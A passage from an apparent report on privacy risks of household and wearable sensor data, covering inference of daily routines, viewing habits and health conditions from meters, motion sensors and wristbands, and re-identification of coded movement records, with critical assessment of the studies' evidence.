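Once the rooms were identified, hourly counts showed the rest of the woman's daily routine. Her bedroom was still from midnight to 3 a.m. and busier after 7 a.m. There was no movement in the kitchen before 8 a.m., which suggested a late breakfast, and the activity there between 5 and 7 p.m. suggested dinner. The couple seemed to get up between 8 and 9 a.m. and go to bed between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. They left home at 08:38 one day and 08:35 the next, and returned just after 11 both times.

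Nobody checked these routines against what the residents did. The software counts an outing only when no sensor fires for an hour, so it would probably miss any trip the woman made without the dog, which could trigger the sensors while she was out. It found one outing in six days, and Lee and colleagues conclude that she usually stayed at home. The log supports only their narrower statement, that she seldom went out with the dog for more than an hour. Six days are also too few to tell a weekly habit from a coincidence.

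Residents rarely see what can be inferred about them from their household data. Kounoudes, Kapitsaki and colleagues (2021), in *User-centred privacy inference detection for smart home devices*, built a web application that shows residents which routines and activities machine learning can extract from their data. They found that a combination of techniques allowed many inferences.

### Television content and household traits

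Television viewing is the best-known example of a preference revealed by electricity meter data. In 2012 Greveler, Justus and Löhr showed that meter readings taken every two seconds could identify the film or channel on a household's screen. Many televisions draw more power for bright scenes than for dark ones, so a film produces a recognisable pattern of rises and falls. Anyone with a copy of the film can calculate this pattern in advance and look for it in the meter data.

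A film can be identified by correlating the television's expected power draw with the home's meter readings, since correlation ignores any constant background load. Suppose an invented film should make the television draw 60, 80, 70, 100 and 90 watts over five readings, and the whole-home meter shows 350, 371, 359, 392 and 378. The correlation is 0.996, compared with −0.57 for a second programme with an expected pattern of 90, 70, 100, 80 and 60. Five readings would match plenty of other films by chance, so a real test needs far more. Greveler and colleagues found that two five-minute stretches were enough, provided that no other appliance interfered much. A kettle that came on during the film would swamp the pattern.

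The finding is now dated. Searching a few dozen broadcast channels is much easier than searching the catalogues of every streaming service, where viewers also start and pause when they like. British meters send readings to a device inside the home every ten seconds, five times less often than in the experiment, and half-hourly readings contain no trace of individual scenes. It is still much easier to infer when the television is on than which title is playing.

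Household traits can be inferred from far less detailed data. Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014) used half-hourly electricity readings from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half, along with survey answers about the residents. They summarised each home's readings in numbers such as its mean consumption and the ratio of morning to midday use, then trained classifiers to predict the survey answers, including employment, income, the number of residents and the type of house. Accuracy exceeded 70% for many traits, but the gain over guessing depends on how common the trait is. If 65% of households share a trait, guessing that every household has it is right 65% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% is a gain of five percentage points.

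Identifying a film requires fine-grained readings from one home and a library of films. Coarse readings that the utility already has are enough to estimate traits, and the labels can come from other people's survey answers, so a household can be profiled even if it has never answered a survey.

Schirmer and Mporas used newer methods, including elastic matching, which compares two curves while allowing one to stretch or shrink in time. They concluded that a home's total consumption carries information about what its residents watch and about their social and economic position. They also forecast the consumption of 700 London households up to a day ahead. For forecasts of more than 20 hours, a model that used only a home's own past had an error of about 5%. Adding neighbouring households' consumption kept the error below 2%, with or without social and economic data, so this is weak evidence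 that social data contribute much of their own.

### Observers who see only encrypted traffic

The inferences so far assume that somebody can read the measurements, but wireless devices also expose information to people who cannot. Encryption hides a message's content, but a nearby receiver can still detect the time, size and signal strength of the transmission. Researchers use the term fingerprinting for recognising devices and their activity from such traces. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting*, Baena, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 531 papers on detection and only 38 on prevention, and see a gap between this research and what works in real homes.

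In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a curious neighbour with basic IT skills, cheap equipment and no machine learning could learn anything private. With the residents' consent, they monitored an ordinary five-room flat for three weeks. It held 10 wireless devices, or 12 when two guests brought their phones.

On a randomly chosen weekday, the laptop sent data steadily from one part of the flat while the resident's phone stayed in the same area, so the researchers inferred that the resident was working from home. Short pauses in the laptop's traffic coincided with the phone moving towards the kitchen or bathroom. In the late afternoon, the laptop stopped sending data and the television and games console became active. On certain weekday mornings, the phone and laptop stopped sending data at the same time. The researchers used these gaps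 to derive a schedule of the resident's absences, but did not try to guess where the resident had gone.

The guests were just as visible, although they owned none of the equipment in the flat. One unfamiliar phone appeared at 21:00 and another at 22:00. Traffic dropped between 01:30 and 02:00, when everyone apparently went to sleep. One guest's phone became active at 04:00, and the resident and the other guest seemed to get up between 08:00 and 09:00. Both unfamiliar phones had gone by about 11:45.

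The resident's phone was the most revealing device in the study. The smart appliances mattered mainly because their locations helped indicate what the resident was doing. For example, a phone near the television suggests leisure, and one near the laptop suggests work. Simple traffic counts were not enough to determine whether a smart bulb was on or what the motion and climate sensors were doing, and the estimated direction was wrong for two of six fixed devices.

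The study demonstrates such inferences in one consenting home and gives no success rate for them. The researchers published no accuracy scores for the routines, so the results cannot be compared with always guessing the most common answer. Three weeks of data include at most three of any weekday. The receivers were in the flat's own living room, and the walls between two apartments might weaken the signals considerably. A burst of traffic at four in the morning could come from a guest checking the time, or from a phone sending data while its owner sleeps.

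### Simple readings and the people who interpret them

People, as well as computers, can interpret household data. The Simplications project (2023–2026) studied what ordinary people infer from simple sensors. According to Anhalt University of Applied Sciences' project page, the reason for the work was that the public knows much less about the risks of humidity, temperature, light and motion readings than about those of cameras and microphones.

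*Simplications* (Kurze and Becker, 2024) describes how researchers lent households a kit of sensors for light, temperature, humidity, motion, air quality and loudness. The kit stayed for 10 to 14 days, and residents could explore their own readings on a tablet. About ten days after the kit had gone, people from two or three households met to look at anonymised extracts and work out together what had happened and in whose home. Börner, Köpferl and colleagues planned the field study for eight households (*Ohne Big Brother und Cloud, aber nicht ohne Probleme*). All data stayed on a small computer in the home. According to *Management von Sensordaten im Smarthome Besonderheiten und Ansätze* (Kurze, Köpferl and Börner, 2025), a kit produces about 350,000 data points a day, but a year of data takes up only about a gigabyte, so storage cost gives nobody a reason to delete it.

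The project's central result is that even simple sensor readings can give far-reaching insight into private life. *Wer wohnt eigentlich in deinen Daten?*, a May 2026 brochure from Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen, illustrates this with a weekday. The hall gets warmer just before seven, the coffee machine draws power and the radio comes on. The living room brightens at about half past seven, and almost nothing happens there between eight and half past four. A reader concludes that somebody gets up early, has coffee with the news and spends the day elsewhere. Kurze and colleagues add that very little knowledge of the household is enough to interpret such data plausibly.

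Someone who knows a household can recognise a sensor reading as a departure from somebody's habits, roughly as software does with a personal baseline. They can also add details that no sensor measured. One chart in a brochure plots brightness in three rooms over a day, with a caption about Paul, who came home from work and forgot to switch off the hall light for four hours. The sensor recorded only that the hall stayed bright. The caption writer added Paul, his job and his forgetfulness, and somebody may have left the light on deliberately for a visitor.

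In another of the brochure's scenes, Anna spends an evening on her laptop in the living room, researching the couple's next holiday. The motion sensor registers little and the light stays dim. Her partner sees this in the app and remarks that she has been sitting around all evening. The readings fit both accounts, so Anna has little evidence against the remark. Kurze and Bischof (2022), in *Wicked Implications for Human Interaction with IoT Sensor Data*, draw on the Chemnitz group's earlier field studies to conclude that simple sensor data alone can usually neither confirm nor refute such a guess. Once several people accept a plausible explanation, it then passes for fact.

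The project's publications describe how people interpret sensor readings but do not count how often their guesses were right, so they do not show whether a flatmate guesses more accurately than a classifier. A wrong guess can still do harm, and people change their behaviour because of the guesses they expect others to make. One participant became reluctant to open the fridge after it got a sensor because she did not want the number of visits to make her look greedy.

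## Inferring health from movement, sleep and household activity

The participant who became reluctant to open her fridge worried about looking greedy. A clinician could read the same sensor quite differently. *In-Home Monitoring Technology for Aging in Place*, a review of monitoring systems for older people, describes an experiment in which people with mild cognitive impairment spent longer looking into the fridge and cabinets than healthy older people did. (Mild cognitive impairment is a loss of memory or reasoning that leaves most everyday abilities intact and sometimes leads to dementia.)

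Software infers health from movement, sleep and household activity in two ways. It can compare a person's data with their own past data, which shows that something has changed, or with data from people who have a diagnosis, which suggests which condition the person has.

### Deviation from a personal baseline

The example household's bed pad recorded a mean of 1.1 bed exits a night with a standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose the resident gets up four times one night. The z-score expresses the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

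*z* = (4 − 1.1) / 0.7 ≈ 4.1

The score shows only that the night was unusual for this resident. In a normal distribution, a value that high would occur about once in 50,000 nights, but nightly counts of bed exits are small whole numbers that don't follow a normal distribution, and 28 nights are far too few to establish how rare a fourth exit is.

One unusual night is weak grounds for an alert, since a late coffee could explain it, so the software can wait for the deviation to repeat. Suppose it alerts a relative when *z* exceeds 2 on three consecutive nights:

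| Night | Bed exits | *z* | Consecutive nights above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Thursday | 4 | 4.1 | 3 |

The relative gets the alert on Friday morning. If an ordinary night had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and nights were independent, three such nights in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 nights, or 22 years. In practice false alarms would be more common, because a cold or a heatwave can disturb a whole week.

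An alert to a relative might read "More bed exits than usual for three nights", without naming a cause. The cause could be a urinary infection, a new medicine, pregnancy, heavy drinking, anxiety or a hot bedroom. A relative who knows that the resident has just changed tablets, or is trying for a baby, can narrow down the possibilities. A vaguer alert would protect the resident better by disclosing less about their nights, but it would give the relative less reason to call a doctor.

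The choice of baseline determines which changes the software detects. With the ten-day rolling window that Mou and colleagues used, a resident who kept getting up four times a night would have a mean of 4 and a score of 0 after ten nights, although nothing had improved. A rolling window therefore suits sudden illness. A fixed baseline can detect slow decline, but it also keeps flagging harmless lasting changes, such as a new job. *Using Learning Techniques to Observe Elderly's Behavior Changes over Time* used a fixed baseline, treating the first month of one resident's 63 days of data as normal. The data came from CASAS, a smart-home research centre at Washington State University, and included no medical information, so nobody could check whether the later deviations were related to health.

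Mou and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for signs of delirium, a sudden state of confusion that infections can bring on in people with dementia. Their five daily markers included agitation, broken sleep and how unpredictably a person moved from room to room. They ran two detectors, both set to flag about 15% of days. Out of 492 days, one flagged 77 and the other 78, but only 29 days were flagged by both. That is 23% of the days that either detector flagged, compared with about 8.5% if both had picked days at random. The detectors evidently responded to something in common, but they differed on most of the flagged days, and without confirmed diagnoses the researchers could not tell which was right.

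An explanation can make an alert easier to check. For a master's thesis, *Using Artificial Intelligence for Some Activity Recognition and Anomaly Identification*, Saragadam (2025) monitored one person's flat for over 90 days and showed the occupant which readings had made each event unusual. Such explanations help protect the occupant against wrong conclusions, but they disclose more than the alert alone if they are sent to anyone else.

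In the Italian project that Bettini and colleagues described, clinicians see such explanations on a dashboard during clinic visits. They are interested in repeated deviations from habit, such as unusually long or short periods outside the home. The project plans to recruit 15 patients whose mild cognitive impairment comes from neurodegeneration, and so is likely to worsen, and 15 whose impairment is typically stable. Comparing the two groups could show whether deviations distinguish them, which monitoring a single resident cannot do.

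### Cognitive decline in the home

Researchers can also train a model across many people. They collect activity streams from people with and without a diagnosis, and the model learns which features separate the two groups. It can then score a new person on those features, even if that person has no diagnosis or long history of sensor data. The labels come from other people's medical records, much as the labels for household traits came from other people's survey answers.

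The Oregon Center for Aging and Technology (ORCATECH) has done much of this work on cognitive decline. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* describes how it fitted sensors in the homes of hundreds of volunteers and collected data for months and years. One of its main measures is walking speed. According to *Use of High-Frequency In-Home Monitoring Data May Reduce Sample Sizes*, four motion sensors sit in a line on the ceiling, each with so narrow a view that it fires only when somebody passes directly underneath. If the first and last are 1.8 metres apart and fire 2 seconds apart, the person walked at 0.9 metres per second. Software then calculates each person's weekly mean speed and its variability, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. With a mean of 0.9 metres per second, a standard deviation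 of 0.09 gives a variability of 10%.

*In-Home Mobility Frequency and Stability in Older Adults Living Alone*, from the ORCATECH group, uses a clinician's diagnosis and counts people as impaired if they scored 0.5 on the Clinical Dementia Rating at a yearly assessment. A score of 0 means no impairment. The sensors take readings every day but the diagnosis changes at most once a year, so a model can learn only roughly when the decline began.

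*Nonwearable Sensor-Based In-Home Assessment of Subtle Daily Behavioral Changes*, a review, describes several ORCATECH results. Hayes and colleagues monitored people living alone for at least six months and found that walking speed and daily activity varied more in those with mild cognitive impairment. Dodge and colleagues followed people for more than three years. They found that both the most variable and the least variable walking speeds were common among people whose impairment mainly affected abilities other than memory, so a rule that flags only irregular walkers would miss the very regular ones.

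The best performance in this literature is from Akl and colleagues, who reached an AUROC of 0.97 using 24 weeks of data at a time. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *Current State of Non-wearable Sensor Technologies for Monitoring Activity Patterns* gives the sample as 79 healthy and 18 impaired people. With only 18 cases, a few unusual people can change the result a lot.

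The CASAS studies are smaller still or further from ordinary life. The same review describes how Dawadi and colleagues used sensors to record 179 people performing scripted household tasks for about an hour. Their models separated healthy people from those with dementia better than from those with mild impairment, but only two participants had dementia, so the comparison is very weak evidence. Another CASAS study, *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared how long residents spent in each part of the home and how active they were there, in four homes with healthy residents and four with residents in decline. Eight homes can suggest which behaviours differ, but they are too few to show how often a model would be wrong about other homes.

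Together, these studies make it likely that household movement carries some information about cognition, but they give no dependable error rate for an ordinary home. Such monitoring could let families and clinicians act on a gradual change without waiting for the next annual visit, and frequent measurements might let drug trials recruit fewer people.

### Urinary infection in people with dementia

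Urinary infections are a better test, because a laboratory can confirm them within days. *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2024) reports on 117 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, monitored with motion sensors and a sleep mat for 27,828 person-days. For the reference diagnoses, clinicians judged 258 urine samples from 64 participants and confirmed 81 infections. The researchers assumed that the three days on either side of each sample had the same infection status, giving 1,752 labelled days. Their best model was a simple logistic regression that used three consecutive days of data at a time.

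For people whose data it had never seen, the model correctly identified 65% of infected days (its recall, or sensitivity) and 71% of uninfected days (its specificity). The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was about 68%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Only about 24% of the test days were infected, so labelling every day uninfected would have been about 76% accurate, compared with about 70% for the model.

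More data about a person does not always produce a better model of that person's health. The model did worse on later days from people it had trained on, detecting only 55% of infections. The researchers suspect that it fitted particular people too closely, some of whom were infected in one period and healthy in the other.

To make the output usable, Capstick and colleagues sorted the scores into Green, Amber and Red. Sensitivity rose to 75% and specificity to 88%, but these figures exclude Amber days, when the model was less confident. When they ran the model on participants' daily data from October to December 2022, 69% of the alerts were Amber. Red alerts averaged 0.06 per person per day, or about one every 17 days.

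The features that contributed most were bathroom visits, night-time breathing rate and the number of previous infections. The last comes from medical history, so the model's performance doesn't measure what sensors alone would reveal. But someone who obtained the sensor readings would still learn how often the person used the toilet at night.

The clinical case for collecting household sensor data is strong. People with dementia may be unable to describe their symptoms, so an infection can go untreated until it becomes an emergency. Tran, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Early Detection of Urinary Tract Infection in People Living with Dementia*, estimate that people with dementia occupy about a quarter of UK hospital beds, and that preventable acute conditions such as infections cause up to 20% of their admissions. Their model detected about 64% of infections two days before the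 urine test.

Such systems have also become easier to use. An earlier system, described in *Machine learning methods for detecting urinary tract infection* (Enshaeifar, Zoha and colleagues, 2019), required participants to measure their own vital signs twice a day. The newer system requires no action from them, which makes it practical for people with dementia, but also means that they no longer knowingly hand over each reading.

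### Parkinson's disease before diagnosis

Between 2013 and 2015, about 100,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database, wore a wrist accelerometer for a week. *Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues, 2023) examines the 196 wearers who were diagnosed with Parkinson's disease more than two years later, on average 4.3 years after the recording. They had moved less than people of the same age and sex at every hour from 7 a.m. to midnight.

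The researchers scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged people who are future patients, averaged over all possible thresholds for flagging. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of future patients in the group. In a group with equal numbers of future patients and matched healthy people, the models scored 0.78, against 0.50 for guessing. In a search for 113 future patients among about 33,000 people from the general population, the score fell to 0.07. That is still about 20 times the score for guessing, but most of the people flagged in such a search would not go on to develop the disease.

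One week of movement data nevertheless outperformed the other data the researchers tested on the general population. Genetic data and blood chemistry each scored 0.01, and lifestyle information scored 0.03. For this disease, the log of a fitness band was more informative than a genetic test result, which many people would guard more carefully.

Later work has made the forecasting claim look weaker. Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection*, applied the same models to German and British volunteers with a sleep disorder that usually precedes Parkinson's or a related dementia. AUROC was 0.72 in UK Biobank, but only 0.59 in the German group and 0.62 in the British one. The researchers suspect that UK Biobank often records the diagnosis years late, so some people counted as future patients already had symptoms when they wore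 the band. Both new groups were small, and five of the 81 features could not be computed, which probably accounts for a little of the drop.

Whether a model detects early symptoms or predicts future ones matters less for privacy than for medicine, because detecting early symptoms can still reveal a disease that is missing from the person's medical record.

### Models that screen for many conditions

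The studies above each built a model for one disease. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of mostly unlabelled data and can then serve many purposes with little further training. In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) trained one called Sensori on the wrist recordings of 91,037 people in Britain and China, and tested it on another 31,603 people, some of them in the United States. The model learned to reconstruct half of each day's five-minute segments from the other half. It also learned to represent two days from the same wearer as more similar than days from different wearers, which is relevant to re-identification. Sensori summarises a day of movement as 768 numbers, from which a simple classifier can predict a diagnosis.

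The researchers compared Sensori with a baseline that used age, sex, body mass index, ethnic background, smoking and alcohol consumption. They tested it on UK Biobank volunteers from regions left out of training. Adding the movement data improved the detection of 52 of 102 existing conditions and worsened it for three. It also improved the prediction of 26 of 87 conditions that people developed over the next six years. With 102 comparisons at the 95% level, about five differences would look significant by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

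Forecasts of mental health conditions were among those that improved most when wristband data was added. Wang and colleagues measured this with the C-index, the share of pairs of people whom a model ranks correctly by who falls ill first. It rose by 0.114 for depression and 0.102 for alcohol problems. The baseline already included the volunteers' reported alcohol consumption, so the wristband added information beyond what they reported. Some of the people later diagnosed may already have been ill. The researchers excluded diagnoses from the first six months, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

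Earlier evidence gave less support for forecasting depression. Schalkamp and colleagues found that people moved less after a diagnosis of depression but not before it. Their result might differ from Sensori's because they used a single average for each person, whereas Sensori uses the pattern of movement over the whole day.

Step counts are much coarser but also carry health information. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (Wu, Zhu and Xu, 2026) describes a model that used only step counts and averaged an AUROC of 0.73 across 21 conditions, with 0.85 for diabetes, 0.75 for high blood pressure and 0.66 for depression. A logistic regression on hand-made summaries of the same step counts averaged 0.71, so most of the information was accessible without a foundation model. Age may explain part of the performance of both models, since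 older people walk less and have more illnesses, and the main comparison included no model that used age and sex alone. Wu and colleagues call step data "inherently privacy-preserving". Step counts do hold less detail than raw movement signals, but an AUROC of 0.85 for diabetes is hard to reconcile with that description.

Other groups have trained models on data from commercial devices. The model in *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) was trained on 40 million hours of Fitbit recordings, with 26 measurements for every minute. Researchers had already used an earlier model of the same design to classify mood and detect anxiety, high blood pressure and insulin resistance. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) found that behavioural records from the Apple Heart and Movement Study added health information to an existing model of pulse signals. A company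 that holds only daily summaries may therefore be able to infer something about its users' health.

Sleep recordings produced the longest list of conditions. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained SleepFM on data from about 65,000 people and reported that it predicted 130 future conditions from one night of sleep with a C-index of at least 0.75, including 0.85 for dementia and 0.81 for heart attack. SleepFM used polysomnography, a clinical recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity, heartbeat and breathing. The example household's bed pad records far less, so it is unlikely to match these results.

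SleepFM also did well on pregnancy complications, but this doesn't show that a sleep sensor could disclose a pregnancy. The model predicted complications that doctors recorded after the sleep study, and it received each patient's age and sex along with the recording. If women of childbearing age made up 20% of a clinic's patients, a program that gave them all the same high score and everybody else the same low one would have an AUROC of about 0.90 for pregnancy complications without using any sleep data. The same caution applies to prostate cancer, where SleepFM's AUROC was also 0.90. None of these studies tested whether home sensors can detect a pregnancy, although comparing a person's sleep with their own baseline could reveal the disturbed nights.

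### When the inference is wrong

The share of positive results that are correct is called precision, or positive predictive value in medicine. AUROC doesn't show this share, because it depends on how common the condition is. Among 10,000 people, 2% of whom have a condition, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 160 of the 200 people who have it and 980 of the 9,800 who don't. Only 160 of the 1,140 people flagged, or 14%, would have the condition.

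The table repeats the calculation for two other groups. Its lowest prevalence comes from *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson's disease diagnosis*, in which 314 of 73,413 UK Biobank wearers, or 0.43%, later received a diagnosis. The highest might apply to patients whose doctor already suspects the condition.

| Share with the condition | Correctly flagged per 10,000 | Wrongly flagged per 10,000 | Positive results that are right |
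|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 34 | 996 | 3% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

The same model's positive results are thus fairly informative in a specialist clinic but mostly wrong when somebody runs it on every customer of a wristband company. With daily testing, even a model with 99% specificity would give a healthy person three or four false alarms a year. Risk scores can also look more certain than they are. Capstick and colleagues found that their model overestimated the risk of infection, so a score of 80% did not mean an 80% chance.

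The harm from a false positive depends on who acts on it. A doctor who knows that 14% of flagged people have the condition can order a better test, though further testing can also cause harm. Dipstick urine tests often give false positives in older people, so a mistaken infection alert followed by a mistaken dipstick result could lead to unnecessary antibiotics. An insurer or employer has less reason to check. Where 2% of people have the condition, a flagged person is seven times as likely as average to have it. That is useful to anyone selecting among thousands of applicants, even though 86% of the people rejected on this basis would be healthy. Rejected applicants lose out whether the inference is right or wrong.

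False negatives cause a different kind of harm. The model in the example misses 40 of the 200 people who are ill, and a relative who trusts the absence of an alert may put off a visit or phone call.

The value of an early warning also depends on what the person can do about it. A urinary infection is treatable, so a carer may reasonably accept some false alarms. Schalkamp and colleagues noted in 2023 that no treatment slowed Parkinson's, and they saw early detection as mainly useful for finding volunteers for drug trials. A laboratory test can clear someone wrongly flagged for a urinary infection within days, but someone wrongly flagged for Parkinson's may have to wait years to find out that the model was mistaken, and an insurer could have acted on the flag long before then.

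## Linking anonymous sensor records back to a person

An inference about someone's health does little direct harm if nobody knows whose health it is, so researchers and companies usually replace names and addresses with codes before sharing sensor data. Re-identification links a coded record back to the person it came from. Movement data can make this possible even when the record contains no location or date of birth.

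### Why movement works as a signature

A measurement helps to identify people if it varies more between them than within one person over time. Walking is one example, because build and habit keep each person's stride fairly steady. The electrical trace of a heartbeat is another. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* that its shape depends on the heart's anatomy.

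Suppose that people's usual walking pace averages 110 steps a minute with a standard deviation of 10, while one person's pace varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. The ratio is about 3.3, so pace alone sorts people into three or four groups. Five independent features with the same ratio would distinguish about 400 combinations (3.3⁵), and ten would distinguish about 170,000. Real features are correlated (tall people tend to take slower steps and have longer arm swings), so the true numbers are lower.

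### Matching two data sets

The attacker needs two sets of recordings, one with names and one without. Suppose an employer's wellness programme holds the example resident's wristband data, and a health study has released records that include diagnoses and have codes in place of names. The resident walks at 112 steps a minute, wakes at 06:52 on average and has a resting heart rate of 61 beats a minute.

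Software calculates the same features for every coded record and measures how far each is from the resident's. It divides each difference by how much that feature typically varies within one person, here 3 steps, 6 minutes and 2 beats. It then squares the results, adds them and takes the square root:

| Coded record | Steps a minute | Wake time | Resting heart rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
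| 17 | 110 | 06:58 | 62 | 1.3 |
| 58 | 124 | 06:49 | 66 | 4.7 |
| 42 | 113 | 07:25 | 60 | 5.5 |

Record 17 ranks first. If that record belongs to the resident, the employer also learns the diagnosis. Many studies rank the records with a trained classifier instead of a distance measure.

Software that ranks a study's anonymous records by their distance from a resident's data will always put one record first, even if the resident never took part in the study. Closed-set tests don't measure this kind of false match, because everyone the attacker looks for is among the candidates. Open-set tests also include people who are not, so the software needs a cut-off, such as a distance of 3, beyond which it reports "no match". Most published success rates come from closed-set tests.

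### Activity totals combined with demographic details

Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, used data from 14,451 participants in two American health surveys who wore a movement sensor on the hip for a week. They added up each person's activity over 20-minute intervals, trained a model on the data from Monday to Wednesday, then used it to match the records from Thursday and Friday. The records also included age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth.

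These are the results for the 2003–04 survey, which had 4,720 adults and 2,427 children:

| Information used | Adults matched | Children matched |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 81% | 62% |
| Activity only | 6% | 11% |
| Both | 95% | 87% |
| Both, with activity as daily totals | 87% | 70% |

The 95% match rate depends mostly on the demographic details. Activity data alone identified 6% of adults, far above the 0.02% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined the activity data with only age and sex, they matched 32% of adults.

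Activity data were much better at telling apart a few people who shared the same demographic details. Among adults, adding activity data removed almost three quarters of the errors made using those details alone. Deleting demographic details from a file may not remove all trace of them. *Interdisciplinary perspectives on privacy awareness in lifelogging technology development* describes an experiment in which wrist movements during everyday activities helped distinguish younger from older people.

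### Wrist movement without demographic details

*WristPrint* (Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues, 2021) matched wristband recordings to people without using demographic details. For ten weeks, 353 participants, all in full-time jobs, wore a wristband that recorded movement 25 times a second. The researchers trained a neural network to place 20-second segments from one person close together and segments from different people far apart. To match a longer recording, they averaged its segments' scores and reported no match if the best average was too low.

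In this open-set test, the anonymous database held 226 of the participants, and the researchers also tried to match people who were not in it. With an hour of walking, the model correctly matched 94% of recordings from people in the database and wrongly matched 1.75% of recordings from people outside it. With ten minutes, the figures were 90% and 2.2%.

The paper's best-known result is a re-identification risk of 96% from one day of data. This is not the share of people whom the model identified. The researchers defined risk as

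risk = *T* × *ρ* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *ρ*)

where *T* is the share of people in the database whom the model matches correctly, *F* is the share of outsiders it wrongly matches, and *ρ* is the share of all participants who are in the database. Here *ρ* is 226/353, or 64%, so a program that always answered "no match" would have a risk of 36%. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, describe the result as re-identifying individuals with 96% accuracy, which drops this distinction.

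The model may also have recognised some wristbands instead of their wearers, because each person's data came from a single device and motion sensors have small manufacturing differences. *Experimental Identification of Smartphones Using Fingerprints of Built-In Micro-Electro Mechanical Systems (MEMS)* describes an earlier study that used two-second recordings of vibration to tell sensors apart, with precision and recall above 87%. Exercise was the most identifying activity in WristPrint and sitting still the least, which suggests that the model relied mainly on the wearer's movement. Either signal helps an attacker whose two recordings come from the same wristband, but only the movement signal would still help after the person buys a new one.

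### Reviews and "pseudo-reidentification"

According to Nebeker and colleagues, a 2023 systematic review by Chikwetu and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* concluded that removing identifiers from wearable data often does not eliminate the risk of re-identification. The review identified gait and movement data as especially sensitive. Its conclusion is a good reason not to treat coded data as anonymous, but it is not an estimate of how likely a particular person is to be identified.

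Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, introduce the term "pseudo-reidentification" for recognising a pattern as unique to one individual without knowing who that person is. Full re-identification also requires a link to a name. The experiments by Na's and Saleheen's groups did not take this step, since both matched coded records to other coded records, but the computation would be the same with names.

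Matching unnamed records can still harm privacy. If one coded file shows that somebody smokes and another shows that the same person has chronic pain, joining them reveals more about that person than either file alone. Anyone who then identifies the person in one file learns what is in both.

The review lists seven studies of signals such as pulse, with accuracies from 55.8% to 97.4%, and one study of glucose monitors, with an accuracy of 86.8%. These percentages are hard to compare because the review does not list how many candidates each study had, and 87% accuracy is much more alarming among 10,000 people than among 10.

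### Larger crowds and later days

Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, measured how success changes with the number of candidates. They used wrist recordings from a later round of the American survey and let software find three minutes of walking for each person. In one test, they drew the training and test seconds at random from the same pool of walking. In the other, the test seconds came from a later day. The table shows how often the right person came first:

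| Candidates | Randomly mixed seconds | Later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 2% |
| 13,367 (10,770 for the later day) | 10% | 0.03% |

Improved models raised the bottom row to 41% and 5%. More walking data also helped, with rates of 97% and 59% for 30 minutes per person and 100 candidates. The gap between the two columns is a reason to distrust any result in which both recordings come from the same day.

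A simple model shows why the success rate falls as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each wrong candidate has the same small chance *p* of looking like a better match than the right person. The right person then ranks first among *N* candidates with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. A success rate of 78% among 100 candidates implies that *p* is about 0.25%, so the model predicts success rates of 29% among 500 candidates and 8% among 1,000.

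The measured rates of 50% and 37% fell much more slowly, probably because some people walk more distinctively than others. Someone with an unusual gait may be identifiable among thousands of people, while someone with an ordinary gait is hard to identify among a hundred. An average success rate therefore understates the risk to people with unusual gaits and overstates it for people with ordinary ones.

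An attacker also doesn't need the right person to rank first. In the test with randomly mixed seconds, one of the improved models put the right person in the top 1% of 13,367 candidates 96% of the time. An attacker could then use age, sex and a few other details to narrow that list of about 134 people considerably. For the later day, the best model put the right person in the top 1% only 32% of the time.

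These results make one of WristPrint's estimates look implausible. Saleheen and colleagues calculated that their model's representation of walking had room for 7.2 × 10¹⁶ distinct people, millions of times the world's population. The calculation assumes that each person's data form a simple cluster, and it is a poor guide to how often the model would identify the right person in a large group.

Sensors that need no wristband also identify people less reliably across sessions. In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people walking past eight types of sensor, including thermal cameras, radar and Wi-Fi receivers. Within a single session, the best systems identified people with more than 99% accuracy for every sensor except radar, which exceeded 80%. Existing methods did poorly when the test recordings came from another session, and radar stayed below 10% in validation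 even after further tuning. Clothing and walking pace can change between sessions, so a model trained on only one session may learn to identify people partly by their clothes.

### When the person may not be in the data

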